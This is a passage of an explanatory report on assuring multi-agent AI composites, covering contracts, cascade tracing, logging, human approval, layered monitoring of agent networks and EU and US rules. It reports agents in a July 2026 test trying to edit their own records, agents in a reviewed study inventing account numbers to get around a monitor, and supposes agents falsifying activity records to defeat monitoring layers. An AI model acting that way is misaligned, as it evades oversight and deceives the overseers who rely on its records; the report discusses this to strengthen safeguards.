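STPA considers the worst case and deliberately leaves out likelihood, so the ministry can't use it to decide whether a 10 per cent risk of escalation is worth taking. It also depends on analysts thinking of the right problems. A diagram of OpenAI's July 2026 test would probably have shown thousands of separate agents, because nobody had planned for them to exchange messages. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA is much cheaper than older methods, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its cost as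 the main obstacle to wider use.

### Contracts between modules

A contract states what a module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies valid information about the agent's authority, and guarantees that the agent will stay within its authorised limit. If A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions and G is the set that satisfy the guarantees, everything the agent does must fall within

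G ∪ (not A)

The "not A" means that the contract promises nothing when an assumption is false.

This would help with the ministry's incomplete logs. If a contract listed complete logs as an assumption, the ministry would know that the nightly gaps from its two depots mattered. A simple program could then check for gaps before the duty officer relied on a report of "no sign of spreading".

Contracts can also expose work that nobody has assigned. The psychology module's contract might assume a description of what the neighbour can see, while the cyber-defence module's contract guarantees only a list of interrupted services. Comparing the two would show that neither module is required to turn "scheduler offline" into "convoys stop". *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes a simpler contract that lists each agent's role, required inputs and promised outputs, which would be enough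 to find this gap.

Software can easily check that a forecast includes a range and a condition, but it can't check whether 10 per cent is the right number. Turning ordinary language into precise rules is also difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A program could therefore enforce a rule exactly as written even though the rule had been mistranslated.

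Blocking individual actions does not make a whole task safe either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, yet the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They often invented account numbers to get around the restrictions. Dantas and colleagues give this result their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two models in one type of work. But the result is a good reason for the ministry to measure completed repairs as well as blocked commands.

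### Following an effect along the supply chain

An auditor can also follow one piece of information through the composite. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that current audits mostly examine either a model or the finished application. Auditors who examine only the model miss what other components do to its output, while those who examine only the application may find a bad result without finding its cause.

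One example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis. The chatbot then receives a crisis plan, and the employee's passing complaint leads to a formal report. Each component worked as intended, but together they changed the meaning of what the employee wrote.

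Neumann and Singh call this a cascade and suggest tracing it through both the components and the organisations that control them. At the ministry, an auditor could start with the cyber-defence module's "nine hours offline" and compare it with what was passed on at each hand-off. If it became "maintenance" in the orchestrator's message, the auditor would know which step to fix and who was responsible for it.

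This approach seems especially useful after something has gone wrong, but Neumann and Singh propose research directions and do not test a method. An auditor would need records from every supplier, some of whom may refuse to share them. Agents that choose their own tools also create a new route for each task, so tracing one task may reveal little about how later ones will run.

### Updates, permissions, records and approval

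The ministry should retest the composite whenever a module changes, even if the supplier has tested the new version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that a module's measured contribution depends on the other parts present during the test. The full factorial test would take too long for every monthly update, so it could be reserved for larger changes, and a fixed set of perhaps 50 simulated crises could run overnight for the rest. The ministry should also keep the previous version so it can revert quickly.

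Narrow permissions limit the damage from problems that the tests miss. Besides keeping the firewall account and the secret reports in different modules, the ministry should give those modules separate log stores so that secret assessments can't leak to a supplier by accident. Doshi and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the agent because instructing an agent to respect them doesn't guarantee that it will.

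For each hand-off, the ministry should record the full message, the time, the module's version and the information the module had received. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists unlogged model calls and unnoticed differences in model version between results as hazards. Modules should not be able to edit these records, because the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test tried to edit such records.

A person should approve anything with serious consequences, such as a disconnection or a message to a foreign government. But too many requests make approval worthless. If the duty officer receives 300 requests a night and has one minute for each, reviewing them takes five hours, and the one that stops the convoys will look much like the rest. Doshi and colleagues would ask for confirmation only where a decision could lead to a real loss.

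Each request should include the main assumption behind the recommendation and the best alternative, because one mistaken forecast can mislead even an attentive officer.

### Safeguards for networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, also suggest safeguards for much larger networks in which agents trade services with one another. They arrange these in four layers:

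- **Rules of the market.** Agents work in an enclosed environment with controlled connections to the outside. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity when it rises suddenly.
- **Standards for each agent.** Agents have to resist malicious instructions and let authorised people stop them, including any work they have delegated.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches for dangerous patterns, while independent people can investigate and intervene.
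- **Outside regulation.** This includes legal liability, insurance and international standards.

Under some of the proposals, an agent might have to deposit money before doing risky work and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Agents that run code could be allowed to contact agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. Some of the monitoring thresholds would be secret so that agents couldn't adjust their behaviour to stay just below them.

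The argument for several layers assumes that they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently missed 10 per cent of dangerous events, only 1 in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if all four relied on the same activity records, and agents falsified those records in 1 per cent of dangerous events, at least 1 in 100 would get through, a hundred times as many.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose signs that a network has gained abilities its members lack. The clearest sign is that the network routinely solves tasks in many fields that none of its agents can solve alone. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for "intelligence cores", which are stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, and for sudden improvements in problem-solving while a group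 gathers resources.

The July 2026 incident suggests that some of these signs could be useful, since software could probably have detected the heavy traffic between agents. But somebody also has to recognise that the traffic matters, which OpenAI's staff failed to do. Heavy traffic can also be normal, since an orchestrator routinely exchanges many messages with its modules.

Nobody has tested the four layers together on a large network, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. They don't say what level of traffic or problem-solving should prompt an overseer to step in. Deposits and market incentives would do little for a ministry with three modules and no market. Such a ministry's best test for collective ability is the factorial one, which compares the whole system with its parts.

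### Developer, integrator and user

Each party should answer for what it can know and control. The developer of a module should disclose its known weaknesses, describe how it tested the module and warn customers before changing it. The integrator should make sure that each module interprets the others' outputs correctly, set the modules' permissions and test the complete system. The user chooses the goal, approves actions and uses the composite only under the conditions for which the integrator tested it. The ministry is both integrator and user, so it would have both sets of duties.

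Suppose the convoys stop and the neighbour escalates. If the cyber-defence supplier concealed that its module misses intruders when logs are incomplete, and the ministry chose the fast plan because of such a miss, the supplier should answer for that failure. If the orchestrator relabelled a halt in convoys as "maintenance", the integrator is at fault. If officials left "without alarming the neighbour" out of the goal, they can't reasonably blame the supplier or the integrator.

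Several of these may happen at once, and then each party can blame another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible without first dividing the blame among its employees. For a composite, the closest equivalent is to hold the integrator responsible first and let it recover costs from suppliers that broke their contracts. This seems fair because only the integrator can examine all the modules together. It would be much less fair if suppliers could refuse to give the integrator the information it needs.

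### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which comes closest to this arrangement for civilian systems, places most duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that builds somebody else's general-purpose model into its own branded product is the provider of the resulting system. Modest extra training does not usually make the company the provider of the model as well; the indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original.

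Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then has to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This would greatly help an integrator, but a supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

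The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components that sets out what information and access they will give the provider. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models.

A power company that used a similar composite to protect its grid could therefore come under the Act, because the high-risk list includes safety components for electricity supply. The company would have to answer for the assembled system even if it hadn't trained any of the models. It is less clear when a routine update to one module would count as a substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on this in June.

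The company has some time to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts.

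None of this would apply to the ministry's composite, because the Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The exclusion covers private contractors as well as governments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies it partly by the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to international law. Because of the word "exclusively", the same software could come under the Act if a civilian agency also used it. Verfassungsblog warns that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw.

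### American laws and defence rules

State laws in the US mainly regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

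These laws may lead to better information about the models inside a composite, but they don't require an integrator to test the combination if it only buys the models. California's law applies indirectly to some composites, because a large developer's framework has to cover dangers from the developer's internal use of its own models. That requirement could cover a group of agents like the one in OpenAI's July test.

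The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, instead requires realistic testing of the complete weapon system, and further testing after changes. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American composite that selected targets for a weapon would therefore need a system test, whoever had built its models. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, and a program that only advises officials is not a weapon, so a US version of the ministry's composite would probably fall outside it for both reasons.

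### Assessors inside the AI companies

Some outside assessors now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

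Such access can reveal composites that form inside a company. The outside investigators of the July incident, for example, relied on OpenAI's internal records. However, the agreements are voluntary and cover only the companies' own work, so the assessors get no access to a ministry's network or to modules from other suppliers. To get an equally independent view of its own composite, the ministry would have to hire assessors, clear them to read its secrets and let them report problems officials would rather not hear about.
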